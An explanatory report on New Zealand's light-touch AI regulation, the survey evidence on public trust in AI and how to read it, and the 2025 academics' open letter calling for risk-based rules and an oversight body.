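# New Zealand public opinion on AI and the country's AI safety groups

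## What is New Zealand's AI policy, and how is public opinion about it measured?

New Zealand has no law specific to artificial intelligence (AI). Its government relies on existing statutes and voluntary guidance, a policy it calls "light-touch", and encourages businesses to use AI more. But in surveys, New Zealanders rank among the populations least willing to trust AI, and academics, civil society groups and several political parties want stronger rules. Far fewer people in the country focus on catastrophic risk from AI (the risk of an event that would severely damage a whole country or the world) and existential risk (the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its future prospects). Their disagreements with the government depend partly on what the current policy covers and partly on how well surveys measure public opinion.

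### The 2025 strategy

The policy took shape in July 2024, when Judith Collins, then the minister of science, innovation and technology, took a paper on AI to Cabinet. She proposed that government regulate only "to unlock innovation or address acute risks", and adapt existing rules instead of writing a standalone AI Act, according to *AI regulation* by the law firm Simpson Grierson. *From innovation to implementation* (2024), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, lists the paper's other tools as voluntary guidance, industry codes, technical standards and audit requirements.

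A year later the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) published the full strategy, *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence: Investing with confidence* (2025). Until then New Zealand had been the only member of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, without one. In the foreword, Shane Reti, who had succeeded Collins as science minister, cited a Microsoft estimate that generative AI could add NZ$76 billion to the economy by 2038, and urged businesses to invest.

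The ministry describes its approach as "light-touch and principles-based". A principles-based law sets out a general duty, such as not misleading customers, and leaves people to work out how to meet it. Most of the relevant laws are also technology-neutral, so the duty is the same whether a person or a machine writes an advertisement. The government promises to update these laws when AI creates new risks or when an old rule hinders a harmless use. It has also adopted the OECD's AI Principles, which cover fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, among other things, but MBIE's *Addressing barriers to AI uptake in New Zealand* says that adopting them requires no "additional regulatory overlay beyond existing law".

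A New Zealand retailer that wants to put a chatbot on its website needs no AI licence and files no AI risk assessment with a regulator, but it has to work out which general laws apply. To help, the ministry issued *Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses* alongside the strategy, and MBIE's *About this guidance* describes it as a voluntary resource. *New AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'* (2025), a commentary from Victoria University of Wellington, groups New Zealand with Japan and Singapore as the most relaxed regulators of AI, with the European Union at the other end. How long the approach will last is uncertain, because the coalition behind it lost its majority in the November 2026 election and still had to negotiate for support, as The New Indian Express reported in *New Zealand PM Luxon loses majority, centrists now kingmakers* (2026).

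### What the existing laws reach

Privacy Commissioner Michael Webster has disputed the idea that AI is unregulated. In a 2024 statement from his office, *New Zealanders more concerned than excited by AI*, he pointed out that the Privacy Act 2020 applies whenever anyone collects, uses or shares personal information, with or without AI. A business that puts customer records into an AI tool must therefore protect them as it would anywhere else. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body for people who work on data protection, describes the Act's limits in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. It says the Act can deal with excessive data collection, poor security and inaccurate records, but does not adequately deal with models whose workings nobody can explain or with what a system infers about a person from other data.

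The Act also provides weak remedies. New Zealanders have no "right to erasure", which would let a person ask an organisation to delete their information. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Annual Report 2025* includes the Commissioner's request for this right, larger penalties and stronger protections against automated decisions. The Commissioner can issue a compliance notice ordering an organisation to fix a breach, but the law firm Buddle Findlay notes in *The OPC's Phase 1 Inquiry* that such a notice cannot carry a civil penalty.

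Consumer law has more force. The Fair Trading Act 1986 bans misleading and deceptive conduct by businesses, and the New Zealand Commerce Commission, which enforces the Act, explains how the ban applies to AI in *Navigating the rise of AI*. A company risks breaching the Act if it advertises with a deepfake (a realistic but fabricated video or recording) of a celebrity praising its product, generates fake reviews, or exaggerates what its "AI-enabled" gadget can do. The maximum penalty for a business is NZ$600,000, and each breach may bring a separate penalty, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026).

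A second consumer statute, the Consumer Guarantees Act 1993, gives buyers a remedy when goods fail. In *Artificial intelligence*, written for the advocacy group Consumer NZ, Vanessa Pratley (2025) gives the example of a fridge whose built-in AI stops working. The buyer can get a refund, repair or replacement even though the fridge still keeps food cold. Pratley found the law much less clear for a chatbot subscription. Since 2003 the Act has treated software as a "good", which must be durable and fit for purpose, but it is hard to say what durability means for a product that its maker keeps changing.

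Pratley also raised the case of a shop's chatbot that wrongly tells a customer they have no right to a refund. The Fair Trading Act requires that a person did the misleading, and the shop might argue that the chatbot was beyond its reasonable control. The Commerce Commission has since told businesses, in guidance of November 2026, that they remain accountable for outcomes whether people, algorithms or AI systems make the decisions, as Xinhua reported in *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026). That is probably the better reading of the law, and a Canadian tribunal reached much the same result in 2024 when it held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. But the guidance creates no new law, and Canadian decisions do not bind New Zealand courts.

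The third support is human rights law. The Human Rights Act 1993 prohibits discrimination on listed grounds, including race, sex, age and disability, in areas such as employment and housing. If an employer's screening software rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, they can complain just as they could if a person had rejected them. But the Act does not require the employer to test the software for bias before using it, or to tell applicants how it scored them. Applicants rejected by a biased program may therefore have no way of knowing that they have grounds to complain.

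Most of this law applies after harm has occurred. In its *Q&As* from a July 2025 webinar, the New Zealand Commerce Commission said that both its statutes deal with past conduct, whereas newer AI and digital laws overseas set rules in advance for particular activities. The Commission still thought its statutes could address many of the consumer and competition harms that people have identified. However, none of the laws described here requires a company to show that an AI model is safe before releasing it, a kind of rule that people worried about catastrophic risk usually ask for.

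### An adopter of AI, and the place of public trust

The strategy focuses on businesses that use AI and offers little to anyone hoping to build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The ministry's reasons are economic. Training such a model takes enormous capital, "often hundreds of millions of dollars", and access to vast datasets that large technology companies mostly control, which favours big economies. MBIE argues that New Zealand would do better to adapt models from companies such as Google and OpenAI to local work. Its examples include Halter, a company that combines AI with wearable devices for cattle, and Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organisation that built a speech recognition model for the Māori language.

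The government still provides some support for AI development. It offers a 15% tax credit on eligible research spending, and AI is one of six priority areas for a fund that supports international research, according to MBIE's *Leveraging New Zealand’s Science, Innovation and Technology System*. The largest new investment in that chapter is NZ$71 million for an advanced technology platform for work on superconductors, magnets and cryogenics. As a result of the overall approach, the companies training the models New Zealanders use are mostly overseas, so any domestic rule for developers would have to bind foreign firms.

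In the strategy, the ministry names four barriers to AI adoption: uncertainty about regulation; perceived complexity, ethics and risk; poor understanding of AI's value; and a shortage of skills. Public distrust is not on the list. All four barriers concern businesses and their workers, and the ethical worries are those of firms deciding whether to buy AI.

The public is a minor subject in the strategy. The ministry expects government support for AI to increase "social licence", meaning the public's informal acceptance of an activity, and it complains that media coverage "often emphasises dystopian scenarios". It acknowledges that Māori communities are interested in AI but also concerned that companies may train models on cultural knowledge without consent. This is a matter of Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should have authority over data about Māori people, language, land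 and culture. Public trust seems to have been more prominent a year earlier. PYMNTS's *From innovation to implementation* reports that the strategy Collins proposed in 2024 aimed to foster public trust as well as economic confidence. In the published version, the ministry mainly expects acceptance to follow from official backing and greater familiarity, and surveys can show whether it has.

### Who asks the public

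Six sources supply most of the survey evidence on New Zealanders and AI.

- The University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, run a study of 47 countries that measures "willingness to trust", meaning whether people are prepared to rely on AI systems and share information with them.
- InternetNZ, the non-profit that runs the .nz domain, commissions a yearly survey on internet use and attitudes from the research company Verian.
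- Auckland University of Technology is a public university whose researchers conduct surveys of their own.
- The University of Otago, the country's oldest university, does academic survey work from Dunedin.
- Ipsos, a market research company with headquarters in Paris, puts the same questions about AI to people in many countries.
- The AI Forum is an industry body with more than 230 member organisations.

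InternetNZ's *New Zealand’s Internet Insights* shows how such a poll works. Verian surveyed 1,003 adults for it between 25 November and 8 December 2025, using online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Panels are cheap and fast, and a pollster can choose members so that the sample roughly resembles the population.

A sample never matches the population exactly, so the pollster weights the answers. Verian weighted them by age, gender, region and ethnicity. Asian respondents were 234 of the 1,003 (23%), but Verian weighted them down to 17% to match the population, so each of their answers counted on average as about 0.73 of a response. Pākehā (New Zealanders of European descent) were 63% of the respondents and were weighted up to 69%, so each of their answers counted on average as about 1.09 responses.

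Weighting can correct a group's share of the sample, but not which of its members take part. People in their seventies who join an online panel, for example, are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age. People who are offline cannot be selected. InternetNZ acknowledges this and warns that its results are "not truly representative of all New Zealanders". The missing people are likely to have the least experience with AI, so an online panel may well overstate how many people use it. The effect on measures of trust is harder to predict.

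### Margins of error

The margin of error is the range within which a survey percentage would fall in 95 out of 100 samples if random sampling were the only source of error. For a result near 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n), where n is the number of people in the sample. With 1,003 people, this comes to about 3.1 percentage points, the figure InternetNZ reports.

The margin of error for a change between two years is wider than for a single year, because chance affects both samples. It is √(3.1² + 3.1²), or about 4.4 points. If agreement with a statement rose from 50% one year to 54% the next, the rise could easily be due to chance, even though it is larger than 3.1 points. A rise to 55% would exceed the margin. But a survey that repeats twenty questions will, on average, show one change outside the margin even if opinion has not moved.

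Smaller groups have much larger margins of error. Verian's sample included 77 Pacific people, for whom the margin is about 11 points, and 169 Māori, for whom it is between 7 and 8 points. These calculations also assume random selection, but panel members volunteered, and weighting adds some error, so the published margin is best read as a minimum.

### Questions and sponsors

A survey's margin of error does not account for the effect of how its questions are asked. InternetNZ asks about AI in two ways. The first question asks whether people are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The second asks how concerned they are that AI may cause each of ten problems, from deepfakes to job losses, with no matching list of benefits. Three of the five points on its scale express some degree of concern. The second question is a reasonable way to rank worries, but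 a poor guide to whether people are worried on balance. InternetNZ asked all 1,003 respondents the second question, but asked the first only of the 912 who knew at least a little about AI.

A sponsor's interests can influence choices like these without any dishonesty. A company that sells AI services has reason to ask what keeps customers from using them, and a group campaigning for regulation has reason to ask about harms. KPMG advises clients on adopting AI, and many of the AI Forum's members sell or use it. The government's strategy relies on research from Microsoft, the IT services company Datacom and the telecommunications company Spark, which all stand to gain from wider adoption. Their figures may be sound, but readers need to know the exact wording of a question and who was asked it before relying on them. Those details are easily lost when others cite the results. MBIE attributes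 a Datacom result on AI use to "larger New Zealand businesses", while the New Zealand Commerce Commission cites Datacom for almost the same percentage but applies it to New Zealand businesses in general.

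## How far do New Zealanders trust AI, and do they want it regulated?

About a third of New Zealanders are willing to trust AI, and four in five believe it needs regulation. Both figures come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest international comparison. It surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries through online panels, with 1,001 to 1,098 respondents in each country. University of Melbourne researchers ran the study, which the university and KPMG funded. Fieldwork ran from November 2024 to mid-January 2025, ending six months before the government published its AI strategy.

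### Trust compared with other countries

The University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) published the New Zealand results in a two-page summary under the same title, and Gillespie and colleagues published a page of Australian results.

| Share of respondents who | New Zealand | Australia | All 47 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| are willing to trust AI | 34% | 36% | 46% |
| accept or approve of AI | 48% | 49% | 72% |
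| believe AI regulation is necessary | 81% | 77% | 70% |
| think current laws and safeguards are adequate | 23% | 30% | 43% |
| intentionally use AI at least every few months | 50% | 50% | 66% |

The gap in trust between New Zealand and Australia is small enough to be due to chance. New Zealand is also not far below the 39% average for advanced economies. The 47-country figure is higher mainly because 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI. New Zealand differs more from other advanced economies on acceptance of AI, for which the advanced-economy average is 65%.

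The 34% combines answers about four subjects: AI in general, generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, and AI that helps managers hire and promote staff. Gillespie and colleagues gave each respondent a description of one subject, chosen at random, so roughly 250 of the about 1,000 New Zealanders in the sample would have answered about each. People also answer differently about relying on AI than about sharing information with it. Across all countries, 57% were willing to share information with healthcare AI, but only 48% would rely on its output.

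In the 47-country survey, 44% of New Zealanders said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Australians were the least likely of any country's respondents to say that the benefits outweigh the risks, at 30%, so New Zealanders were at least as positive as Australians. EY (2025), a survey by a consultancy that advises companies on AI, found the opposite order, with 28% of New Zealanders saying that the benefits outweigh the negatives, compared with 37% of Australians and 51% of people in its other markets. In both surveys, the two countries were much less positive about AI than most others, but neither survey is good evidence about which of the two is more sceptical.

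### Whether concern is growing

InternetNZ's yearly survey is the best record of how public opinion has changed, but its waves are easy to mix up. InternetNZ dates the latest one 2025, the year of its fieldwork, while Lensen, Plaut and colleagues call it the 2026 report in *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?*

In that wave, 52% of the 1,003 respondents were extremely or very concerned about AI's impact on society and another 30% were a little concerned, according to InternetNZ's *New Zealanders concerned about AI harm and impact on society*. AI ranked tenth among the 19 worries about the internet that Verian asked about. More people were highly concerned about children seeing inappropriate content (71%), the security of personal data (64%) and misinformation (64%).

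InternetNZ has asked New Zealanders every year since 2023 whether they are more excited or concerned about AI. Among those who knew at least a little about AI, the share more concerned than excited was 42% in 2023, 44% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. With samples of 853, 857 and 912 people, the margin of error for a change is about 4.6 points. The 3-point rise from 2024 to 2025 is within that margin. The 5-point rise since 2023 is just outside it, but rounding could explain that, and weighting makes the true margin wider. Verian describes the increase as not significant.

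The result is somewhat different among all respondents, because more of them now know something about AI. The more-concerned group grew from roughly 36% of everyone surveyed in 2023 to 43% in 2025, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of the increase comes from people who used to know nothing about AI and now know enough to be concerned.

A larger change in the same report is probably an artefact of how the 2024 figure was calculated. InternetNZ says the share of people highly concerned about insufficient regulation rose from 53% in 2024 to 64% in 2025. But the 2024 figure was 62% when InternetNZ first announced it, in Scoop's *Concern About AI Remains High Amongst New Zealanders*. In 2024, 857 of the 1,001 respondents knew something about AI, and 62% of 857 people is 53% of 1,001. The same arithmetic turns the original 68% for malicious use of AI into the 58% in the later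 report. Verian seems to have originally asked only the 857, then later recalculated the results as shares of the whole sample. If so, the closer comparison is between 62% and 64%, which is no real change.

The 2023 figures are harder to reconcile. Scoop's *New Zealanders Concerned About Malicious Use Of AI, Study Shows* reported that 72% were concerned about malicious use, but the later report gives 51% for the same year. Calculating the percentage from a different group of respondents would only lower the 72% to about 61%, which doesn't explain the whole gap. This makes the reported growth in specific worries since 2023 unusable, though the level of concern in the latest wave can still be used.

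Ipsos also found little change. It asks separately whether products and services that use AI make people nervous and whether they make people excited, so people can say yes to both. In Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025), 66% of New Zealanders were nervous, the second-highest share of 31 countries after Australia's 67%. In the 2026 edition, which covers 32 countries, 65% of New Zealanders were nervous and 40% were excited, down from 44% excited a year earlier, according to Dann in *65% of New Zealanders remain nervous about AI in products and services*. Even with 1,000 respondents each year, neither change would exceed the margin of error.

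The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, found that 65% of Australians thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, up from 52% in 2024 (Xinhua, *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits*, 2026). Almost all of the rise had happened by March 2026. If New Zealanders have followed the same path, the 44% from early 2025 is now too low, but none of the New Zealand surveys has repeated that question in a way that would show this.

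The newest New Zealand evidence is a University of Otago survey of 972 people, conducted in September 2026. The researchers describe the results in *New Zealanders disagree about AI's benefits* (2026), an article for a general audience in The Conversation. General attitudes to AI split roughly into thirds. Respondents agreed much more about risks, and 74% were highly concerned about deceptive media made with AI. Nine months earlier, InternetNZ had found 68% highly concerned about harmful content such as deepfakes. The questions differ too much to call this a rise, but fabricated media is at or near the top of people's worries in both surveys.

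### What people want from regulation

The 81% of New Zealanders who believe AI regulation is necessary did not have to say what kind. Across the 47 countries, majorities favoured international laws (76%), co-regulation between government and industry (71%) and regulation by national governments (69%), so many respondents must have approved of all three. Respondents did not have to choose between a new AI Act and better use of the Privacy Act, or weigh rules against slower adoption. A New Zealander who supports the light-touch approach, which promises to update existing laws, could also agree that regulation is necessary.

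The government has more reason to worry that only 23% think current safeguards are sufficient, since its policy assumes that existing law mostly works. But only 6% of New Zealanders in the study knew of any AI regulations or policies in their country, so the 23% figure measures whether people feel protected and is weak evidence of what they think of particular laws. The demand for action against AI-generated misinformation is clearer, with 89% wanting laws and other measures to combat it.

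Many people who want regulation probably doubt that it can work. For the New Zealand part of the World Internet Project, an international series of surveys on internet use, Auckland University of Technology (AUT, 2025) surveyed 2,063 internet users between March and May 2025. Only 23% believed that AI can be regulated, and the most common reason for doubt was that it is "already too late". No survey has asked the same people both whether regulation is necessary and whether it is possible. But if this result and the 81% both describe the population accurately, at least 58% of New Zealanders (81% minus 23%) think regulation is necessary without believing it is possible.

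AUT found a similar split on jobs. Of its respondents, 52.2% expected AI to cause large-scale unemployment, but 71.7% were not worried about losing their own job. Both answers can be reasonable, since a nurse or a retired person may expect other people to lose their jobs. They suggest that, for now, respondents worry about job losses more for the country than for themselves.

The government's own use of AI has less support. In June 2026 the Public Service Association, a union, published a Talbot Mills poll in which 53% of New Zealanders rejected a plan to use AI to do some of the work of 9,000 public servants whose jobs the government wanted to cut. PSA's *Poll* (2026) appeared on the day the union launched an election campaign against the government, and the question combined AI with job cuts, which many people would oppose anyway. Kantar New Zealand, a market research company, found that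 support for AI in public services depended on trust, transparency and human oversight, and that people strongly opposed letting AI handle personal data unsupervised.

The AI Forum of New Zealand's research does not settle these questions. In a productivity study for the Forum's *Who should I believe when it comes to AI?*, a team at Victoria University of Wellington openly invited New Zealanders, not just businesses, to describe how they use AI. But people chose whether to take part, and the study was not about trust or regulation.

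### Who is most concerned

In InternetNZ's latest survey, 60% of women were highly concerned about AI's impact on society, compared with 44% of men. Among men, 17% were more excited than concerned, compared with 7% of women. Some of the gap may not be specific to AI, because women were more concerned than men about all 19 internet problems the survey listed.

Concern about AI's effect on society was almost the same among people under 30 (52%) and those 70 and over (56%). But many younger people were also excited, so only 40% of those under 30 were more concerned than excited, compared with 58% of the oldest group.

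Asian respondents were the most positive. 29% were more concerned than excited, compared with 52% of Pākehā, 54% of Māori and 57% of Pacific people, though the Pacific figure comes from a very small sample. Asian respondents also reported knowing more about AI and using it more often.

Māori and Pākehā feel nearly the same about AI overall, but they differ over data. In the same survey, 61% of Māori were highly concerned about the security of their personal details online, compared with 43% of Pākehā, a gap well beyond chance. So were 56% of Asian and 77% of Pacific respondents. This question was about the internet in general, but the Otago researchers also found differences over data between Māori, Asian and Pākehā respondents in their survey on AI.

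For Māori, the issue is wider than the security of personal data. *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, June 2026) reported warnings from Māori experts that AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger protections. Training a model on Māori language or stories without permission breaches Māori data sovereignty even if no individual's details leak. General surveys cover privacy as an individual matter, so they probably miss much of this concern.

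### How many New Zealanders use AI

Estimates of how many New Zealanders use AI range from half to four-fifths. Two commercial surveys are at the upper end. EY's *From adoption to autonomy* (2026) reports that four in five use it. The other is the *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), for which the research firm Perceptive surveyed 1,001 adults on behalf of One NZ, a telecommunications company with an interest in customers accepting AI. AUT's *AI Adoption in New Zealand* (2026) reports that only half of New Zealanders use AI regularly.

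| Survey | When | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025 | Intentional use at least every few months | 50% |
| AUT | March to May 2025 | Regular use | About half |
| InternetNZ | November to December 2025 | Any use in the past 12 months | 79% |
| InternetNZ | November to December 2025 | Use at least weekly | 58% |
| EY | Published January 2026 | Any use or interaction in the past six months | About 80% |
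| One NZ | March 2026 | Knowingly interacting with an AI-powered service | 76% |

The results differ mostly because the surveys define AI use differently. Gillespie and colleagues asked how often people "intentionally use AI tools" and told them to leave out AI that works in the background, such as in email filters and search engines. InternetNZ counted AI in search engines, which was the most common kind of use, and AI for navigation. Someone whose only use of AI is reading the summaries above their search results counts as a user in InternetNZ's survey, but probably not in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues.

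Use has probably grown as well, since the low estimates are also the oldest, but the definition changed, so we can't tell by how much. Some trade reports give 69% as New Zealand's figure in the University of Melbourne and KPMG study, but in the study's own summary, 69% is the share who reported that AI had improved efficiency and cut time spent on repetitive tasks.

In all the surveys, AI use falls with age. AUT found that 45% of people aged 16 to 24 use AI frequently, compared with 4% of those 75 and over. One NZ found a narrower gap, with 89% of those aged 18 to 34 using AI and 62% of those 55 and over, as expected given its looser definition of use and wider age bands.

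### Why trust is low

One common explanation is that New Zealanders do not understand AI well enough to trust it. Some international evidence supports this. Gillespie and colleagues found that people with AI training report more trust, and that emerging economies have more of both training and trust. But they caution that their statistical models show association, not cause, and people who already like AI may be the ones who sign up for courses.

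Trends within New Zealand count against the idea that people distrust AI because they are unfamiliar with it, and weaken the government's expectation that familiarity will bring acceptance. The share of InternetNZ's respondents who felt they knew at least a fair amount about AI rose from 22% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, but concern did not fall. In Ipsos's surveys, the share who said they understood AI well rose steadily from 62% in 2023 to 73% in 2025, while New Zealand remained among the most nervous countries. But the groups in InternetNZ's survey who know most about AI (men, young people and Asian respondents) are also the least worried, so Ipsos goes too far in suggesting that more understanding goes with more distrust.

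Another possibility is that people distrust AI because it has harmed them. The New Zealand summary gives a figure of 33% for people who have experienced or observed negative outcomes. This must be an average across a list of problems, since 59% reported the loss of human interaction alone, so it is not the share of people whom AI has harmed. Gillespie and colleagues also asked these questions only of respondents who had experience with the kind of AI covered in their version of the survey. The Australian average is slightly higher, at 37%, while trust is about the same. One NZ claims that experience shapes trust more than perception does, which is plausible, but a single survey cannot show whether the experience or the trust came first.

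Weak safeguards are a more plausible explanation. New Zealanders are less likely than Australians, and much less likely than people worldwide, to think current protections are adequate. In Australia, 83% said they would be more willing to trust AI if there were assurances such as monitoring and international standards, though people often mispredict their own behaviour. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in the European Union, which has an AI Act, were no more likely than those in other advanced economies to consider their laws adequate. But the Act's first obligations took effect in February 2025, just after the fieldwork, so this finding is weak evidence of whether rules build trust once they are in force.

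New Zealanders may also be growing more cautious about technology in general. In 2019, 90% of InternetNZ's respondents thought the positives of the internet outweighed the negatives. The share had already dropped to 84% by 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and was 72% in 2025. Some of the distrust of AI therefore probably has causes older than generative AI, although nobody has tested whether the people who became more negative about the internet are the same people who distrust AI.

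The remaining explanations are mostly conjecture. InternetNZ's chief executive, Vivien Maidaborn, thinks the findings reflect how fast AI has spread. In its strategy, the government complains of dystopian media coverage, but Betts found in a Victoria University of Wellington thesis that more New Zealand news articles on AI mentioned benefits than risks, and that their tone was more often positive. People may still remember the alarming stories more.

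## Who is calling for AI regulation, and how have politicians answered?

Surveys show that most New Zealanders want AI regulated, but not what kind of regulation they want. A group of academics published a more specific call for regulation in an open letter to party leaders around the start of September 2025. Labour and the Greens have since taken up parts of it. National and ACT, two of the three parties in the outgoing coalition, mostly want to keep relying on existing law.

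### The open letter

Andrew Lensen, Cassandra Mudgway and Chris McGavin wrote the letter. Lensen directs the AI programme at Victoria University of Wellington, Mudgway is a senior lecturer in law at the University of Canterbury, and McGavin runs a company, LensenMcGavin AI, with Lensen. Lensen declares the company as a potential conflict of interest in the Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation*, which collects comments from all three and from five signatories. Pulse+IT, a digital health news site, reported on 1 September 2025 that more than 20 of the country's leading AI academics had signed. The research initiative behind RAISE's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for a Smart Economy* writes that its own leadership "spearheaded" the letter.

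The experts called for regulation without opposing AI itself. They "know this technology's potential more than most", they wrote in a passage reprinted in The Spinoff's *Flight of the Conchords and AI*, but any powerful technology needs good governance. As evidence, they cited the public's low trust in AI and a list of harms, which Michael Daubs, a University of Otago media researcher and signatory, summarises as fabricated information, gender and racial bias, and possible breaches of privacy.

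They asked for "risk management-based" regulation and a national AI oversight body. They wanted National and Labour to develop the regulation together so that it would have bipartisan support. Under such a system, legal duties grow with the harm an AI product could do. In McGavin's example, a spell checker would face few requirements and a facial recognition tool many more.

Lensen and McGavin left the legal form of regulation open. Lensen considers the European Union's AI Act a good starting point but thinks New Zealand doesn't need anything as complex. McGavin would accept either a standalone AI Act or changes to existing statutes. He also wants any law to give weight to Māori data sovereignty and to Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown.

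By early November 2025 more than 500 people had signed the call for AI regulation, according to The Spinoff's *Politicians are happy to use AI. Are they willing to regulate it?* (2025). They included members of the public, businesspeople, some of them from AI start-ups, and the Green Party's co-leaders, Chlöe Swarbrick and Marama Davidson. Anyone can sign through the campaign's online form, *Endorsement of NZ's AI Experts Call for Bipartisan AI Regulation*, so the later signatures are evidence of support, not expert agreement.

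### Where the signatories see gaps

Mudgway makes the most precise legal argument, about sexual deepfakes. "Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photograph of a woman into a fake nude, and people have used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to undress women in public posts. The Crimes Act 1961 makes it an offence to record someone intimately without consent, but only if the victim was in a place where they could reasonably expect privacy. A deepfake doesn't meet that condition because the scene it shows never happened. The Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 can deal with some abusive content after the fact, but it predates generative AI, and Mudgway doubts that it is adequate for tools that copy abuse across hundreds of accounts. It is also unclear who the offender is when a chatbot produces sexual content in a conversation with a child.

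Lensen's examples concern decisions by government. The Official Information Act lets people find out why an agency made a decision about them, such as one on an accident compensation claim. An agency that relied on a system that cannot explain its output will be unable to answer fully. Lensen also argues that the Bill of Rights Act bans ethnic discrimination but does not address models trained on biased data. This example is weaker because such discrimination is already unlawful, though hard to detect. Benjamin Liu, who teaches AI law at the University of Auckland, shares the concern about government, and argued in *Now's our chance to lead on AI regulation* (2025) that officials who use AI owe the public more transparency because AI increases the power of the state.

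Kevin Shedlock, a computer scientist of Ngāpuhi, Ngāti Porou and Whakatōhea descent, signed because of the risks to Māori. Shedlock warns of deepfakes of Māori leaders, invented accounts of the Treaty, and biased software in the courts, the health system and school funding. These are mostly predictions. Shedlock mainly asks for a governance model that treats Māori as a Treaty partner, which would let them help make the rules as well as be protected by them.

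Ali Knott, a professor of AI at Victoria University of Wellington, signed despite opposing a New Zealand law on how companies develop AI. Knott thinks only coalitions of countries can oversee large multinational developers. Many countries send a national AI safety institute to international discussions about this, but New Zealand had no such institute and was missing from some of the discussions. An oversight body could represent New Zealand there.

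Knott also wants the body to notice when an ordinary bill becomes a bill about AI. Knott's example is the Fair Digital News Bargaining Bill, which would make search engines negotiate with New Zealand news companies over the use of their stories. Google now puts AI summaries above its search results, which draw on those stories and keep readers from clicking through to them. Knott thought neither side of Parliament had recognised how much more important this made the bill.

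Other signatories were more cautious about what the rules should be. Olivia Erdelyi, a legal scholar at the University of Canterbury, warned that too much regulation, or the wrong type, hinders an economy as too little does. Joshua Yuvaraj of the University of Auckland thought informed policymaking was more urgent than any particular regulatory model. The signatories agree that the current approach is inadequate, but not on what should replace it.

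### A counterpart to the Christchurch Call

In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques and livestreamed part of the attack on Facebook. Two months later New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. In April 2026 Lensen and colleagues, including Daubs, suggested that a push for fairer, safer AI could be New Zealand's next such initiative.

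Lensen and colleagues' argument is partly economic. They think a small country could make its name in responsible AI, rather than compete in the "AI race" in which business leaders often worry New Zealand is falling behind. They propose that the government build on its voluntary guidance by agreeing clearer expectations with industry, and invest in local products that meet them. Companies could then use the country's reputation for responsible AI to stand out abroad.

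They go too far in seeing "a clear mandate" for this in recent survey findings, because people can worry about AI without supporting this remedy. The comparison with the Christchurch Call is also imperfect. The Call dealt with a narrow kind of content that a few large platforms could take down, whereas the harms in the open letter range from biased hiring to fraud. Voluntary commitments also would not satisfy Daubs's own earlier demand for binding, statutory rules.

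### The case against new rules

The government's main defence is that existing laws already apply to AI and that it can update them as gaps appear. MBIE expects this approach to give businesses clarity. Laws that don't mention AI also cover new AI products without anyone having to redefine the term. One academic critic of the 2025 strategy replied, in comments to the Science Media Centre, that a chunk of the existing law is out of date and that other countries have done more to regulate the technology giants, many of which are also among the largest AI companies.

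The critics are right about deepfakes, and ACT, a party in the governing coalition, has put forward a bill to fix the problem. But the bill shows that Parliament can close a gap without a general AI law, and McGavin would accept a revision of existing statutes. The remaining dispute is about how quickly to look for gaps and whether anyone in government should have that job.

National also argues that a small country does better by copying rules that others have tested. Penny Simmonds, its technology spokesperson, told RNZ, the public broadcaster, that National wanted New Zealand to be "fast followers of good practice", according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026). Larger countries then suffer the consequences of mistakes in the rules. Foreign companies also find it easier to comply with rules they already know, and might delay releasing products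 in a small market with unusual rules.

McGavin starts from the same premise and wants New Zealand to use its "laggard status" to study other countries' laws and write a better one. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether other countries' laws offer enough to copy yet. McGavin named two models, the EU's Act and Australia's proposed mandatory guardrails, but the Australian government dropped that proposal in December 2025 and chose to rely mostly on existing law. Its decision also weakens Lensen's claim, in The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?*, that New Zealand looks out of touch because its trading partners all have some version of AI regulation.

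Simmonds also warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios". A rule against a harm that never occurs still costs businesses money from the day it takes effect, and governments are often slow to repeal rules. Lensen answers that AI is already doing harm and says that people ask nearly every day about the latest case. This is a good answer for deepfakes and scams, but it is less convincing for some of the campaign's other examples, such as Lensen's story of a health start-up whose diagnostic tool works badly for Māori and Pacific patients. Lensen worries that politicians will wait for a case of mass fraud or child abuse before acting, and a risk-based law is meant to apply before then.

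The last argument is that if new obligations put smaller firms off using AI, the country would lose much of the productivity gain. MBIE reports that 67% of large firms use AI but 68% of small and medium-sized ones have no plans to, and it expects clear policy and less regulatory uncertainty to help. Albert Bifet, who directs the University of Waikato's AI institute, raised a related concern with the Science Media Centre, that warnings about AI may help companies that want to protect their business by banning open research and freely available models.

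The campaigners reply that the lack of rules holds adoption back. Erdelyi argues that legal uncertainty already keeps adoption below the best level, and Lensen says companies are "sheepish" about AI's benefits because the public distrusts it and the rules are unclear. Both sides blame uncertainty, but they disagree about whether new law would add to it or reduce it, and neither has New Zealand evidence that settles the matter. A risk-based law would at least spare most small firms, if writing marketing emails counts as low risk, as Lensen suggests it should.

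### The parties' policies in 2026

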